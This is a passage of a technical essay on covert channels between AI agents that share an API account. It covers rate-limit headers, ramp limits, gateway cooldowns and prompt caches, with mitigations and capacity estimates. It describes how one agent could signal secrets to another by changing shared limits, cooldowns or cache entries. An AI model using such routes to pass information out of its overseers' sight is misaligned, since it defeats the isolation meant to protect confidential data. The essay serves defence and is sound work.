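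With a separate cap of 20,000 for each agent, the contract agent can't affect whether the website agent's requests are refused. But noninterference also requires that the contract agent not affect the rest of the response. If the headers report how many tokens the *organization* has left, the website agent can still observe the contract agent's use, even though neither agent ever reaches the organization's limit.

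As mentioned earlier, Anthropic's headers for combined tokens describe the most restrictive limit in effect. This can reveal something even if the agent looks only at the size of the limit and ignores the number of tokens remaining. Take the two caps of 30,000 again, leave out output tokens for simplicity, and suppose that the website agent has been idle:

- If the contract agent has used 5,000 tokens, the organization has 35,000 left and the website agent's workspace has 30,000. The workspace's limit is more restrictive, so the header gives a limit of 30,000.
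- If the contract agent has used 15,000 tokens, the organization has only 25,000 left. Its limit is now more restrictive, so the header gives 40,000.

The size of a limit can reveal usage even though it is only a setting. When it changes from 30,000 to 40,000, the website agent can infer that somebody else has used more than 10,000 tokens. Rounding the number of remaining tokens wouldn't prevent this. The example assumes that "most restrictive" means having the fewest tokens left, which Anthropic doesn't specify.

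With two caps of 20,000, the organization never has fewer tokens left than the website agent's workspace, so the header should always describe the workspace's limit. If the contract agent uses up its allowance, the two figures can be equal, and it isn't clear which limit the header would describe. Caps of 19,000 would avoid the tie by keeping the organization's figure at least 2,000 higher.

OpenAI's headers may be less well separated. When a project has its own token limit, OpenAI may add headers for the project alongside the general ones. Its sample values are 60,000 for the project limit and 150,000 for the general one. If the general figures cover the whole organization, an agent that receives both can tell its own project's use from everybody else's, which is more than it could learn without the split. An evaluator can check either provider by sending only occasional small requests from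 one workspace or project, using a large known number of tokens in another, and seeing whether any header in the first one changes.

### Limits that an administrator can't divide

Splitting one limiter does nothing for the others. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*, which describes how to read and change limits from a program, shows which ones an administrator can set for a workspace. Together with Anthropic's general documentation, it gives this picture:

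| Limit on the Claude API | Can a workspace have its own cap? |
|---|---|
| Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | Yes, for each group of models |
| Web searches per second | Yes |
| Calls to the batch service per minute | Yes |
| Requests waiting in the batch queue | No |
| File operations | No |
| Creating and reading hosted agents | No |
| Growth in token use (the ramp limit) | No |
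| Monthly spending | Yes, with exceptions in the default workspace |

An administrator has to set each of the three limits in the first row. If the company divides only the input tokens, the agents still share the organization's request and output limits.

Models that share a limit are easier to handle. The Claude API applies a workspace's cap to the whole group of models, so two agents need only two caps, however many of the group's models they use. Anthropic sometimes moves a model to another group, so a company should recheck the groups from time to time. OpenAI sets project limits for each model, but some model families share one limit across the organization. OpenAI gives the example of a shared limit of 3.5 million tokens per minute. If two projects each use three models from that family, their six caps must average no more than about 583,000 tokens per minute to stay within the shared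 limit.

The batch queue is harder to deal with. It holds requests that a customer has submitted for later processing, and all of the organization's models share it. The API returns an error if an administrator tries to set a workspace's share of the queue. In the Start tier, the queue can hold 200,000 requests and one batch can contain 100,000, so two full batches fill it. A request stays in the queue until the model has processed it, which may take much longer than refilling a token bucket. OpenAI also limits the input tokens waiting in its batch queue, and counts a batch's tokens until the job is complete.

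An agent can exhaust the limits on files and hosted agents without using any model tokens. Anthropic's service for hosting agents allows an organization 300 requests per minute to create agents, sessions and other resources, and 1,200 to read them, both well below its request limit for Claude Fable 5.2. Uploading, listing, downloading and deleting files all count toward one organization-wide limit.

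The company can't divide these limits, but it can keep its agents away from them. Kemmerer's conditions require both agents to have access, so denying it to either one prevents a channel. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* explains how to restrict a key to particular endpoints, the separate addresses for an API's different functions. On the Claude API, a gateway can do the same by forwarding only requests to the model.

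Agents can't be kept away from the ramp limit, because it applies to the model requests that both need to make. Dividing the rate limit between them doesn't help either, because the ramp limit depends on the whole organization's recent peak. But if all the caps add up to less than the ramp limit's starting amount, the ramp limit shouldn't affect anyone. Caps that low could be a severe restriction, and Anthropic warns that the starting amount varies between models and can change. It also says that a burst within a few seconds can count as a sharp increase, so low per-minute caps might not be enough.

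OpenAI has a similar limit. As a rule of thumb, it advises customers whose traffic has reached a million input tokens per minute to increase it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it measures this growth for each project or for the whole organization.

Monthly spending is easy to divide in principle. In the Start tier, the two agents could have $250 each. But a cap on Anthropic's default workspace, which every organization has, may miss some of the use there, including sessions of hosted agents. The organization's cap counts all of it, so the company should keep such use out of the default workspace or leave room for it. OpenAI lets an administrator make a project's spending limit a hard one, but enforcement lags slightly and spending can end up a little above the limit, so these caps need a margin too.

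OpenAI's file storage quota resembles the disk quota that Millen came across decades ago. OpenAI states on a help page that each project has its own 100 GB quota, but the sample error message on that page gives 100 GB as the limit for an organization. If the error message is right, an agent in one project could fill the space that an agent in another project needs.

### Keys, workspaces and gateways

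Separate API keys do not by themselves give agents separate allowances. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* states that all the keys in a workspace share its rate limits. The same is true of keys in one Claude workspace or one OpenAI project. Each agent that the company wants to isolate needs its own workspace or project as well as its own key. Anthropic allows 1,000 workspaces by default and OpenAI 2,000 projects, which is enough for permanent agents but not for a system that starts thousands of temporary ones.

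Whether separate allowances work also depends on the type of key. On the Claude API, some keys always run in one workspace, while others let the caller name the workspace in a header on each request. An agent with the second type of key can choose among the allowances of the workspaces its account can access. If the website agent's workspace is one of them, the agent could use that allowance directly, and dividing the limits would have no effect. OpenAI's service accounts, which represent programs instead of people, work only within one project.

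An evaluator can confirm the arrangement from the Claude API's responses, which include the workspace that each request counted toward. Changes to a workspace's limits can take up to about an hour to take effect, so the company should wait that long after saving the new settings before it starts the agents.

A gateway can set much finer limits than a provider does. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes how a popular gateway can limit each key, team, agent or session. The gateway usually calls the provider through one account, so the provider still sees a single customer, and the gateway's limits have to add up to less than the provider's. The company should add up the limits per agent, not per session, because an agent could otherwise exceed its share by opening more sessions.

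Two of LiteLLM's defaults can undo the split. Larger installations run several copies of the gateway, which keep their usage counts in a shared Redis database. If Redis fails, each copy counts separately. With three copies and two agents that are each allowed half of the provider's limit, either agent could then use one and a half times the whole limit. When an agent exceeds its limit for one model, LiteLLM can also send the request to another model, where that limit doesn't apply. If both agents fall back to the same model, they may share an allowance again. An administrator can turn off both behaviours, but more requests will then fail.

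Some gateway features that sound like fixed reservations still let keys share capacity. LiteLLM's *Dynamic TPM/RPM Allocation* describes its reserved share as a floor and lets other keys borrow idle capacity. Customers with separate quotas may also share other parts of a gateway. In *Cooldown Landmines* (2026), customers with their own keys and quotas share the cooldown during which the gateway stops using a model endpoint.

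### What splitting costs

Many engineers would object to fixed allowances. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* lists limits that don't adapt to the current load as a common mistake, because they waste capacity when the system is quiet, and recommends letting each customer exceed its usual share at such times. That is good advice for customers who merely compete for capacity, but it conflicts with noninterference. If the website agent can borrow capacity the contract agent isn't using, how much it can borrow depends on how much the contract agent uses.

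A fixed split can roughly double the quota a company needs. Suppose the company has ten agents whose use varies independently, each with a mean of 100 units per minute and a standard deviation of 100. It wants enough quota to cover three standard deviations above the mean. With separate allowances, each agent needs 100 + 3 × 100 = 400 units, so ten agents need 4,000. In a shared pool, the means add up to 1,000, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of agents, to 100 × √10, or about 316. The pool therefore needs 1,000 + 3 × 316, or about 1,950 units.

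Separate allowances require less extra capacity when there are fewer agents. Two such agents need 800 units separately, 28% more than the 624 they need together. The extra capacity is also smaller if the agents tend to be busy at the same time, as they would be if they all served the same office. If their use rose and fell in perfect step, the pool would need 4,000 units, the same as separate allowances.

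A company that can't get a higher limit has to accept delays instead. If it divides 1,950 units equally among its ten agents, each gets 195. An exponential distribution is a reasonable model of each agent's demand, since it never goes below zero and its mean equals its standard deviation. Under that model, each agent's demand would exceed its share in 14% of minutes, and at least one agent's would in 78%. The shared pool would run short in less than 1% of minutes.

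These figures are for quota, not money. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for the tokens customers use, so a company whose limits are far above its needs can split them at no extra cost, even if some allowances go unused. Claude Fable 5.2's Start-tier limit, split equally among ten agents, would give each 50,000 input tokens per minute. That would be ample for an agent that answers short questions but tight for one that reads long contracts.

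Splitting a monthly quota wastes far less, because busy and quiet minutes largely cancel out over a month. If every minute were independent of the others, ten separate monthly quotas would need only about 1% more in total than one shared quota. Real workloads also vary from week to week, which increases the waste, but dividing the monthly spending cap probably still wastes little. It also closes the part of the channel with the longest-lasting effects.

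### Grouping agents by trust level

The company doesn't have to separate agents that are allowed to talk to each other. Gligor suggests dividing resources by security level as an alternative to dividing them by process. Applied to an API account, this means that agents at the same level share an allowance and each level has its own. For *n* agents in *g* groups of equal size, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the requirement at three standard deviations is

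*nμ* + 3*σ*√(*ng*).

For the ten agents above, this gives:

| Groups | Agents in each group | Units needed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,342 |
| 5 | 2 | 3,121 |
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 |

Splitting the agents into two groups requires only 20% more quota than one shared pool. If just one agent handles secrets, the company could give it 400 units and let the other nine share 1,800, for a total of 2,200, which is 13% more than the shared pool needs. I expect a few groups to suit most companies better than one shared pool or a separate allowance for each agent.

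Agents in the same group can still use the channel, so the groups have to match the company's rules about who may learn what. A simple ranking by sensitivity may not capture those rules. For example, a law firm might have two agents working for opposite sides of a merger. Their files are equally confidential, but the agents must not share an allowance. Gligor's definition of a leak covers this case because it includes information that reaches an "incomparable" level as well as a lower one. Agents that could share an allowance under the secrecy rules may also need separate ones to protect integrity, as with the earlier pair in which one agent reads strangers' emails and the other approves payments.

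Groups can also take turns. Gligor describes a scheduler that lets programs run at the same time on shared processors only if they have the same security level. A company could similarly run its confidential agents at night and its other internal agents by day, with a gap long enough for the token buckets to refill. The timetable has to be fixed, because if the daytime agents start whenever the confidential agents finish, their starting time carries information. The night's use may still affect the ramp limit in the morning, and it will certainly count toward monthly spending, so the spending cap would still need to be divided.

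If the rules forbid communication in only one direction, the company can recover some of the wasted quota. The website agent is allowed to send questions to the contract agent, so it does no harm if the contract agent learns how busy the website agent is. A gateway could give the website agent a fixed bucket and pass any units that don't fit to the contract agent. Heinanen and Guerin's pair of token buckets works this way, with the second bucket receiving the first's overflow. The website agent's allowance would still depend only on its own requests. If it received 400 units per minute and used 100 on average, the contract agent would gain about 300.

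## What agents still share after the quota is split

Separate buckets only control which requests the limiter admits, so agents can still affect each other in other ways. A request may pass through a gateway that tracks recent failures, and it runs on servers that many customers use at once. The provider may also apply limits based on the whole organization's earlier activity.

### A gateway's failure records

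When a model endpoint returns errors, a gateway usually stops using it for a while and sends requests elsewhere. This cooldown saves each customer from discovering the same fault. In the version of LiteLLM that *Cooldown Landmines* tested, the gateway keeps one cooldown record for each endpoint, shared by all customers. The default cooldown is five seconds, and a single 429 error can start one if the gateway has another endpoint to use.

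A 429 often reflects a customer's limit rather than a problem with the endpoint. When one key has used up its limit, the endpoint can still serve everyone else, but the shared record makes it unavailable to them too. The researchers found two ways this can happen.

In the first, one customer's key exceeds its own limit at the gateway. The gateway refuses the request without contacting an endpoint, but its failure handler sometimes still records the refusal as an endpoint's failure. In the test, two such refusals moved another customer from its usual endpoint to a fallback. Even a perfect split of the quota would not prevent this, because the first customer exceeded only its own allowance. When the researchers had the gateway mark its own refusals so the failure handler would ignore them, the other customer kept its usual endpoint.

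In the second case, the gateway admits the requests but the endpoints run out of capacity. In one test, each key could make 15 requests a minute, and the two main endpoints could take six each. After one customer made 14 requests, all within its allowance, the gateway sent the other customer's request to an endpoint labelled EU instead of US. The allowances broke the rule from the last section because they added up to 30 requests a minute, and the main endpoints could take only 12. Smaller allowances should prevent this, unless the provider refuses requests for another reason, such as the ramp limit.

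The cooldown can also outlast the shortage that caused it. In a test with a 15-second cooldown, the endpoints answered direct requests three, six and nine seconds after a burst, but the gateway still refused the other customer each time. In another test, short bursts took up no more than about 4% of a 90-second period, yet about two thirds of the other customer's requests failed.

The main experiment had five pairs of runs on a gateway with four worker processes that shared their cooldown records. The endpoints were simulated, so the researchers could exhaust them and let them recover. In each run, one customer sent 12 requests, the endpoints recovered, and another customer then sent 12. The standard gateway sent 54 of the second customer's 60 requests to a fallback. The researchers then changed the gateway so that a 429 started a cooldown only for the customer that received it, and none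 of the 60 requests went to a fallback. Other errors still started a cooldown for every customer, because they usually point to a fault in the endpoint.

The drawback is that when an endpoint really has no capacity left, each customer has to find out separately. The median number of requests reaching the endpoints rose from 10 to 17 with four customers taking turns, and from 15 to 209 with 64 customers at once. A one-second cooldown for everybody also let the second customer back in, but it let the first one back in too and raised the number of attempts from 10 to 20.

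*Cooldown Landmines* studies interference, not messaging. It shows, in Kemmerer's terms, that one customer can alter a shared record and so change what another customer gets. For a covert channel, the second customer would also have to distinguish a deliberate change from an ordinary fault, and the two would need to agree on what the change meant. The researchers didn't test either condition.

Millen's counting method gives an upper bound on such a channel's capacity. Suppose the website agent checks the endpoint every second, no real faults occur, and the contract agent can start a cooldown at any moment. Any period then consists of one-second gaps and five-second cooldowns, so *x*⁻¹ + *x*⁻⁵ = 1 and the capacity is 0.41 bits per second. With a 30-second cooldown, the capacity falls to 0.12 bits per second. Longer cooldowns therefore slow the channel, but they also block honest agents from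 the endpoint for longer.

The same records can affect the integrity of a decision even when no agent sends a message. The researchers set up a vote among five participants. Four used a language model through the gateway, and the fifth always gave the same answer. When the fifth participant's requests were refused, the endpoints used by the other four went into cooldown, so only the fifth participant's vote counted. All eight decisions that had gone against it changed in its favour. When the researchers required at least three valid votes, the system made no decision, which is safer but still lets one participant block the others.

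Kong, another gateway, behaved similarly when the researchers turned on an off-by-default feature that evaluates endpoints by the errors customers receive. Regular test requests from the gateway restored service after about nine seconds.

A company can avoid sharing these records by giving each group of agents its own endpoint entries, with different identifiers and not just different names. In a public AWS example that the researchers examined, one model and its fallback have the same identifier, so a cooldown would remove both. The researchers had not reported the problem to LiteLLM's maintainers when they wrote the paper, so later updates may not have fixed it.

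### Limits that remember past use

Past usage affects the ramp limit on the Claude API for longer, since the limit follows the organization's recent peak. The contract agent can raise the limit quickly, by up to one step a minute, but the limit falls only after the organization has used less for long enough that the old peak no longer counts. Anthropic doesn't publish how long that takes.

Suppose the contract agent can raise the peak by up to ten whole steps in an hour, at most one per minute. If the website agent learns the limit only at the end of the hour, it sees one of 11 values, which is 3.5 bits. If it learned the limit every minute, it would also know when each rise occurred. There are about 93 billion ways to place up to ten rises in 60 minutes, or 36 bits. The website agent is unlikely to get readings that often, because the exact figure appears only when a request exceeds the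 ramp limit and is refused. The agent would have to keep increasing its own use too fast, and any requests that succeeded could raise the peak themselves.

With a gateway, the company can divide the permitted growth as well as the quota. If each of the two agents may exceed its previous minute's use by at most half a step, their combined use grows by at most one step, and the ramp limit should never block either agent. Input and output tokens have separate ramp limits, so the gateway has to apply the rule to both. It also has to smooth out bursts of a few seconds. An agent that has been idle for a minute must build up its use again from nothing, so this arrangement is poor for irregular work. Anthropic exempts its batch service from ramp limits, but agents using that service would share the batch queue instead.

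The monthly spending cap normally stops the agents at most once a month, which limits the channel to the 15.4 bits calculated earlier.

That changes if an administrator restores access by moving to a higher tier or raising the company's own limit, because the agents can then reach the new limit too. If they reach the limit four times in a 30-day month, the timing can convey about 57 bits, nearly enough for a 64-bit encryption key. Separate spending limits prevent this with few drawbacks. A company that keeps one shared cap shouldn't raise it automatically, and should at least find out why the agents reached it before raising it.

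### Shares that follow demand

Some gateways avoid the waste of a fixed split by adjusting each agent's share to demand, so one agent's share reveals something about the others' demand. As of November 2025, LiteLLM's documentation described dividing a model's quota among API keys according to which keys were active in that minute. With an equal division, a key that had 60 tokens per minute to itself would have 30 once a second key became active. The first key's user could learn from this whether the second key was active, which gives up to one bit a minute, or 60 bits an hour. That is nearly twice the estimate for the busy Claude account, and the signal is less noisy because the share doesn't depend on how much each active key uses.

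By November 2026, LiteLLM described a different rule, based on recorded use instead of the number of active keys. In one of its examples, a model can take ten requests a minute, nine of them reserved for production and one for development. Until use reaches a threshold of 50%, any key may borrow idle capacity. After that, the gateway holds each group to its reservation for the rest of the minute. If production makes its requests first, development should get the following:

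| Requests by production | Requests available to development |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 |

With five possible outcomes, development can learn up to log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits a minute about production's use.

A lower threshold reduces the leak but also the benefit of sharing. In another of LiteLLM's examples, two teams each have half of a model's 1,000 tokens per minute, and team A always wants more than it can get. With a threshold of 50%, team A gets about 500 tokens whether team B is idle or busy, as it would under a fixed split. With a threshold of 80%, it gets about 800 when team B is idle and 600 when team B wants its full share. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest reservation, no group can borrow beyond its reservation, so the shares no longer depend on demand.

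Even then, the token limits are approximate, because the gateway counts a response's tokens only after the response is complete. If the gateway runs as several copies, some may start enforcing the reservations up to a minute late. The refusal message can also leak information, because it gives the model's total use to a tenth of a percent, such as 52.8%. There are 501 such values from 50% to 100%, enough to carry about 9 bits. The company should remove this figure before the message reaches an agent.

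### Changing the shares rarely

Processor designers have a similar problem with the cache memory that several programs share, and some designs resize each program's part according to demand. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Untangle*, separate the resulting leak into what the system changes and when it does so:

*L* = *H*(*S*) + E[*H*(*T*ₛ | *S* = *s*)].

*S* is the sequence of decisions to expand a part, shrink it or leave it unchanged, and *T*ₛ is the timing of a particular sequence *s*. The second term is the average uncertainty about the timing for someone who already knows the decisions. In the paper's example, a program produces one of two equally likely sequences, which leaks 1 bit. One sequence always has the same timing, and the other has two equally likely timings. This adds 0.5 bits on average, for a total of 1.5 bits.

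If the system makes decisions only at fixed times, the second term is zero. The first is at most the logarithm of the number of choices, summed over all decisions. The researchers simulated a processor with nine possible sizes for each part, so a conventional design leaks up to log₂ 9 (about 3.2) bits per decision.

Untangle lowers this estimate by basing the timing of its decisions on a program's progress and excluding activity that depends on secrets from its measure of demand. It also sets a minimum wait between decisions and delays each change by a random amount. On average, workloads leaked 78% less than under the conventional design, with about the same performance. A user can also set a total leakage budget, and once it is used up, the program's partition stays the same size.

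The 78% probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. Someone has to mark which activity depends on secrets, which existing tools can do for a cryptographic library, but nearly everything the contract agent does depends on the contracts. The company can still use the conservative bound of 3.2 bits per decision and choose how often to change the shares:

| Shares change at most | Maximum leak in 30 days |
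|---|---|
| Every minute | 137,000 bits |
| Every hour | 2,280 bits |
| Every day | 95 bits |
| Once | 3.2 bits |

With a budget of 10 bits, the company could change the shares three times. An agent might demand extra capacity just to use up the budget. That would leave the others with an unsuitable share, but the leak would stay within the budget.

Work on response times suggests changing an agent's share only when it has become too small. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) delays a system's outputs to limit how much information their timing carries. Zhang, Askarov and Myers later summarize the method in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. Outputs follow a schedule until the system falls behind, and then it switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the expected time. Apart from the number of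 outputs, only these switches leak information. In an experiment with a web page, the bound on leakage was below 850 bits for 100,000 requests, and the page took about 30% longer to load.

The company could treat quota the same way. Suppose the contract agent starts with 10,000 of the 500,000 tokens per minute, gets twice as many whenever its share proves too small, and never gives any back. Its share can double only five times, because a sixth doubling would exceed the limit. If the website agent notices the minute of each doubling, it learns at most 70 bits in a month. If the share can double only at midnight, and at most once a night, the maximum falls to 17 bits. However, the contract agent might have to wait five nights for enough quota, and it would keep that quota through quiet periods.

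### Waiting for the same servers

However the company splits its quotas, both agents' requests go to servers that run the model. If a long prompt from the contract agent makes the website agent wait, the delay is a channel, much like Ghassami and Kiyavash's shared queue. The risk is greatest for a company that runs its own model on one or two servers. A large provider has many servers, so two particular requests are less likely to delay each other.

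Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, tested this on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs. They randomly sent either a very long prompt (131,000 tokens to Anthropic, 98,000 to the others) or a 64-token one. At about the same time, they sent short requests and measured how long each took to return its first token. If the long prompt had kept the servers busy, these answers should have started later.

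The researchers report an *advantage*, which is zero if the delays don't help them guess which prompt they sent and one if they always guess right. For a single short request, the advantage was at most 0.019 on Anthropic's API, 0.037 on OpenAI's and 0.035 on Gemini's. An advantage of 0.037 means guessing correctly 51.9% of the time. Comparing groups of short requests sent before and after the prompt didn't reveal its length either, and all the results were within measurement noise. The long prompt's own answer was clearly slower, so the test could detect delays.

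For a signal with two possible values, the advantage is also an upper limit on bits per observation. With an advantage of 0.037, sending one bit would take at least 27 observations, many of them requiring a prompt of 98,000 tokens. This is good evidence that waiting times are a poor channel on these services. However, the tests covered only one model from each provider, and a model that runs on fewer servers might behave differently.

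### Prompt caches

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an agent's instructions. A *prompt cache* stores the model's intermediate results for that text so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse them. When a request does so, called a *cache hit*, the answer starts sooner and the request costs less. The response usually also states how many tokens came from the cache, and on the Claude API those tokens don't count toward the rate limit. If two agents share a cache, one can therefore learn whether the other recently sent a particular text.

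Other agents' traffic hides this signal much less well than it hides token use, because an unrelated agent is unlikely to send the same long text. A single lookup can convey up to one bit. But the lookup usually also stores the text, so repeating it reveals nothing new until the entry expires, five minutes to 24 hours later.

Splitting the quota also separates the caches with some providers but not others. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI shares its prompt cache across an organization, so putting the agents in different projects doesn't separate their caches. Anthropic's API separates caches by workspace, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud share Claude's cache across an organization.

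A gateway can undo this separation. Sun and colleagues connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer detect text that another had sent.

The gateway can insert a different marker into each group's prompts so that text from one group never matches text from another. It has to choose the marker itself, based on the authenticated key. Placing the marker after public instructions that all the groups use keeps most of the savings, and in the researchers' model it raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. But one group could still learn whether another had recently used the cached instructions they share. Putting the marker first prevents this too, but it ends all cache sharing between groups. On the Claude API, a request uses the cache only if it includes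 an option to do so, so the gateway could instead remove this option from the contract agent's requests.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that a provider that keeps one shared cache can't hide the hits just by delaying the faster answers. A hit saves the server time, and every request waiting behind it finishes earlier by the same amount. On an otherwise idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. With recorded production traffic using up to half the server's capacity, a single attempt could reveal whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. Random delays cut the advantage to 0.1 only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response.

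Sun and Xiao also prove a more general limit. A customer can observe any benefit it gets from text cached by others, such as a faster answer. So if a customer must learn nothing about the others' text, it can't benefit from that text, and only the provider can keep the savings. If the provider tolerates a small advantage *ε*, the customer's gain from text that *k* other accounts wrote is at most of order *kε*.

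Isonomy is designed to give the savings from cache hits to the provider. It makes each hit look like a miss in its timing, usage figures and bill, while the servers use the saved time for other work. The rate limit also has to count a hidden hit as a miss, or the counter would reveal it. In one test, Isonomy kept 98.4% of the throughput of an unprotected shared cache, while separate caches for each account kept 94.5%. It doesn't hide the effect on requests waiting behind a hit, so it is meant only for services where customers can't detect each other's load. The three commercial APIs appear to meet this condition.

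Sun and Xiao also tested an attacker inside the victim's account, the case closest to two agents sharing one API account. With a separate cache for each account, the attacker identified the victim's prompt among eight candidates in 28% of trials, as often as with no protection. Under Isonomy, the attacker did no better than guessing, which would succeed 12.5% of the time.

Isonomy is a research system that customers can't add to a provider's servers. A company that runs its own model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, can give each trust group a different *salt*. vLLM mixes this value into the cache's index so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. This separates the groups' caches, but their requests still wait in the same queue unless each group has its own server.

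## Hiding, delaying, adding noise and auditing

A company that can't get a limit high enough to divide among its agents has to leave them on a shared pool and weaken the channel instead. A gateway is the best place to do this, because all the agents' requests can pass through it. The gateway must be the only program with the provider's key, since an agent with its own key could call the provider directly and get the unaltered responses.

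### Hiding the counters

The gateway can start with the counter readings. In the Start tier, the three counters for Claude Fable 5.2 can carry up to 27.6 bits per response, whereas learning whether a request was refused gives at most one. The gateway doesn't have to remove every figure, because some of them don't depend on the other agents:

| Part of the response | Depends on other agents' use? | What the gateway can send |
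|---|---|---|
| Size of the limit | Sometimes | A fixed figure |
| Remaining allowance | Yes | Nothing, or a count of the agent's own use |
| Time until the allowance is full | Yes | Nothing |
| Wait before retrying | Yes | A fixed wait plus a random extra |
| Reason for a refusal | Yes | One message for all temporary refusals |
| Cost of the agent's own request | No | The original figure |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a draft that separates these figures in a similar way. The April 2026 working copy of *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes one header for the policy, such as 100 requests per minute, and another for the remaining allowance. The policy should stay the same from one response to the next, so a gateway could send only the policy header, and each agent could pace itself by counting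 its own requests. The working copy also includes an optional figure for how much of the allowance each request uses, so that a client doesn't have to work it out from two successive readings of the remaining allowance.

The draft also defines a *quota partition*, a division of a server's capacity among clients, users or resources. Each partition has its own quota, and a *partition key* in the headers can identify it. Polli and colleagues advise servers to keep sensitive information out of these keys and to build them only from information in the request. A key built this way can't reveal what other agents are doing, but it can show an evaluator which agents share a quota.

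In its section on information disclosure, the May 2026 draft of *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, 2026) advises servers not to give untrusted parties capacity figures that would help them overload the system. It also warns that if error responses count against a quota, a malicious client could probe the server to learn about another user's traffic. This is a side channel, and the section doesn't discuss clients that cooperate. The draft is not yet a standard, and Anthropic and OpenAI use their own headers.

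Polli's draft says that an intermediary that is outside the service and doesn't understand its quota shouldn't make the quota look more generous than it is, including by stripping the headers. An intermediary that does understand the quota may announce a stricter limit if it also enforces that limit, so a gateway can replace the provider's figures with its own.

The gateway could also round the remaining allowance more coarsely. With steps of 50,000 tokens instead of 1,000, a sender that uses 10,000 tokens on average could convey at most 0.78 bits per reading instead of 4.83. This assumes, as before, that the sender doesn't know how close the level is to the next step, which is less likely to hold here because the bucket takes six seconds to refill by one step.

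Another option in the draft is to send the headers only when the quota is nearly exhausted, which Polli suggests for performance. If they appeared only at or below 10% of the 500,000-token limit, a response could still carry 5.7 bits, down from 9.0, counting the headers' absence as one possible signal. On a busy account, the remaining quota would often be low enough for the headers to appear.

Hiding rate-limit headers from clients removes the information they use to slow down before reaching the limit, but a gateway can read the headers and slow them down instead. *HiveMind* reports a simulation with 11 agents in which turning off the scheduler's tracking of rate limits caused no agents to fail, because its other parts compensated. Turning off its automatic retries caused seven to fail. The test was small and used a mock API, and the full scheduler lost no agents in this test but 18% in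 another run of the same scenario. The results still suggest that retries in the gateway matter more than letting agents read the counters.

With uniform errors, an agent can't distinguish a brief rate limit from an exhausted monthly cap, so it may keep retrying for days. The gateway should log the original error for the company's staff and stop the affected agents itself. If it gives every refused agent the same wait, they may all return at once, so Polli suggests adding a random amount to the times that servers announce. The random amount must not depend on how much of the pool remains.

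### Delaying refusals

Even when the counters are hidden, an agent can observe refusals and delays. Gligor recommends slowing a resource-exhaustion channel by adding a delay only when a request fails because the resource has run out. Such failures are rare in normal operation, so the delay has almost no effect on performance until somebody uses the channel.

Millen's method shows how much this helps. Suppose an admitted request takes one second and a refused one takes two. As in the earlier example, the capacity is about 0.69 bits per second. If the gateway holds each refusal until ten seconds have passed, the equation becomes

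*x*⁻¹ + *x*⁻¹⁰ = 1,

and the capacity falls to 0.26 bits per second. Refusals take five times as long, but the capacity falls by only 62%, because a sender can adapt by causing fewer of them.

| Time for a refusal | Capacity in bits per second | Share of refusals at capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.69 | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 0.26 | 16% |
| 39 seconds | 0.10 | 7% |
| 60 seconds | 0.07 | 5% |

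Reaching the lower American threshold of 0.1 bits per second requires a 39-second delay. Gligor's simpler method, which treats both outcomes as equally common, would give only 0.18 bits per second for the ten-second delay.

These figures assume the agent makes one request at a time and waits for the result. An agent that can send another request in the meantime, or give up after two seconds, can avoid the delay. The gateway therefore has to refuse or hold the agent's other requests until the delay is over, even if the agent has closed the connection.

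The gateway also has to cover every route to the same limit. Gligor found that several Unix commands could reach the same shared variable, and suggested putting the delay in the low-level code that they all use. But that delay has to be long enough for the fastest route, so it slows the others more than necessary. On an API account, the equivalent is a single delay in the gateway instead of separate ones in each agent's client library. Gligor also recommends making delays adjustable, so that administrators can measure how much each one slows the system.

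The slowdown for honest agents depends on how often the limiter refuses their requests. An extra eight-second delay per refusal adds an average of 0.08 seconds per request if the limiter refuses 1% of requests, but 1.6 seconds if it refuses 20%. A client library that retries twice could wait half a minute before reporting a failure. Refusals may not be rare on a shared account. When *HiveMind* simulated ten agents sharing a limit of 50 requests per minute, with no other faults, all ten failed unless the scheduler coordinated them. Gligor's advice therefore suits an account with spare capacity better than one that is always at its limit.

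### Queues and fixed time windows

The gateway can queue a request until there is enough quota instead of refusing it. This removes refusals but leaves a delay that depends on the other agents, as in Ghassami and Kiyavash's model. Automatic retries, whether in the gateway or in client libraries, have a similar effect. However, if at least half of the recent requests fail, *HiveMind*'s scheduler rejects every agent's requests for about ten seconds, so one agent's failures can become visible to all the others.

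A gateway can make delays less informative by releasing answers only at fixed times. *AgenticOS* proposes a policy layer that groups agents' external requests into fixed time windows and a gateway that pads structured outputs to standard sizes. According to the paper, the windows may add latency, and the choice among several acceptable answers remains a channel. The design is conceptual, so there are no measurements of how much the windows reduce the leak.

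*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a working system that uses time windows. Deterland runs customers' virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. It replaces each machine's clock with a count of the instructions executed, and holds inputs and outputs until the end of a fixed interval. An outside observer can learn at most one bit from the timing per interval, namely whether the machine finished its work before the deadline.

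The price is a delay of two to three intervals for each input or output operation. In some configurations, the overhead was below 10% for heavy computation or work that tolerates delay, but interactive work suffered more. If a gateway achieved the same bound with similar delays, the company's choice would look like this:

| Length of window | Maximum leak per hour | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,600 bits | 2 to 3 seconds |
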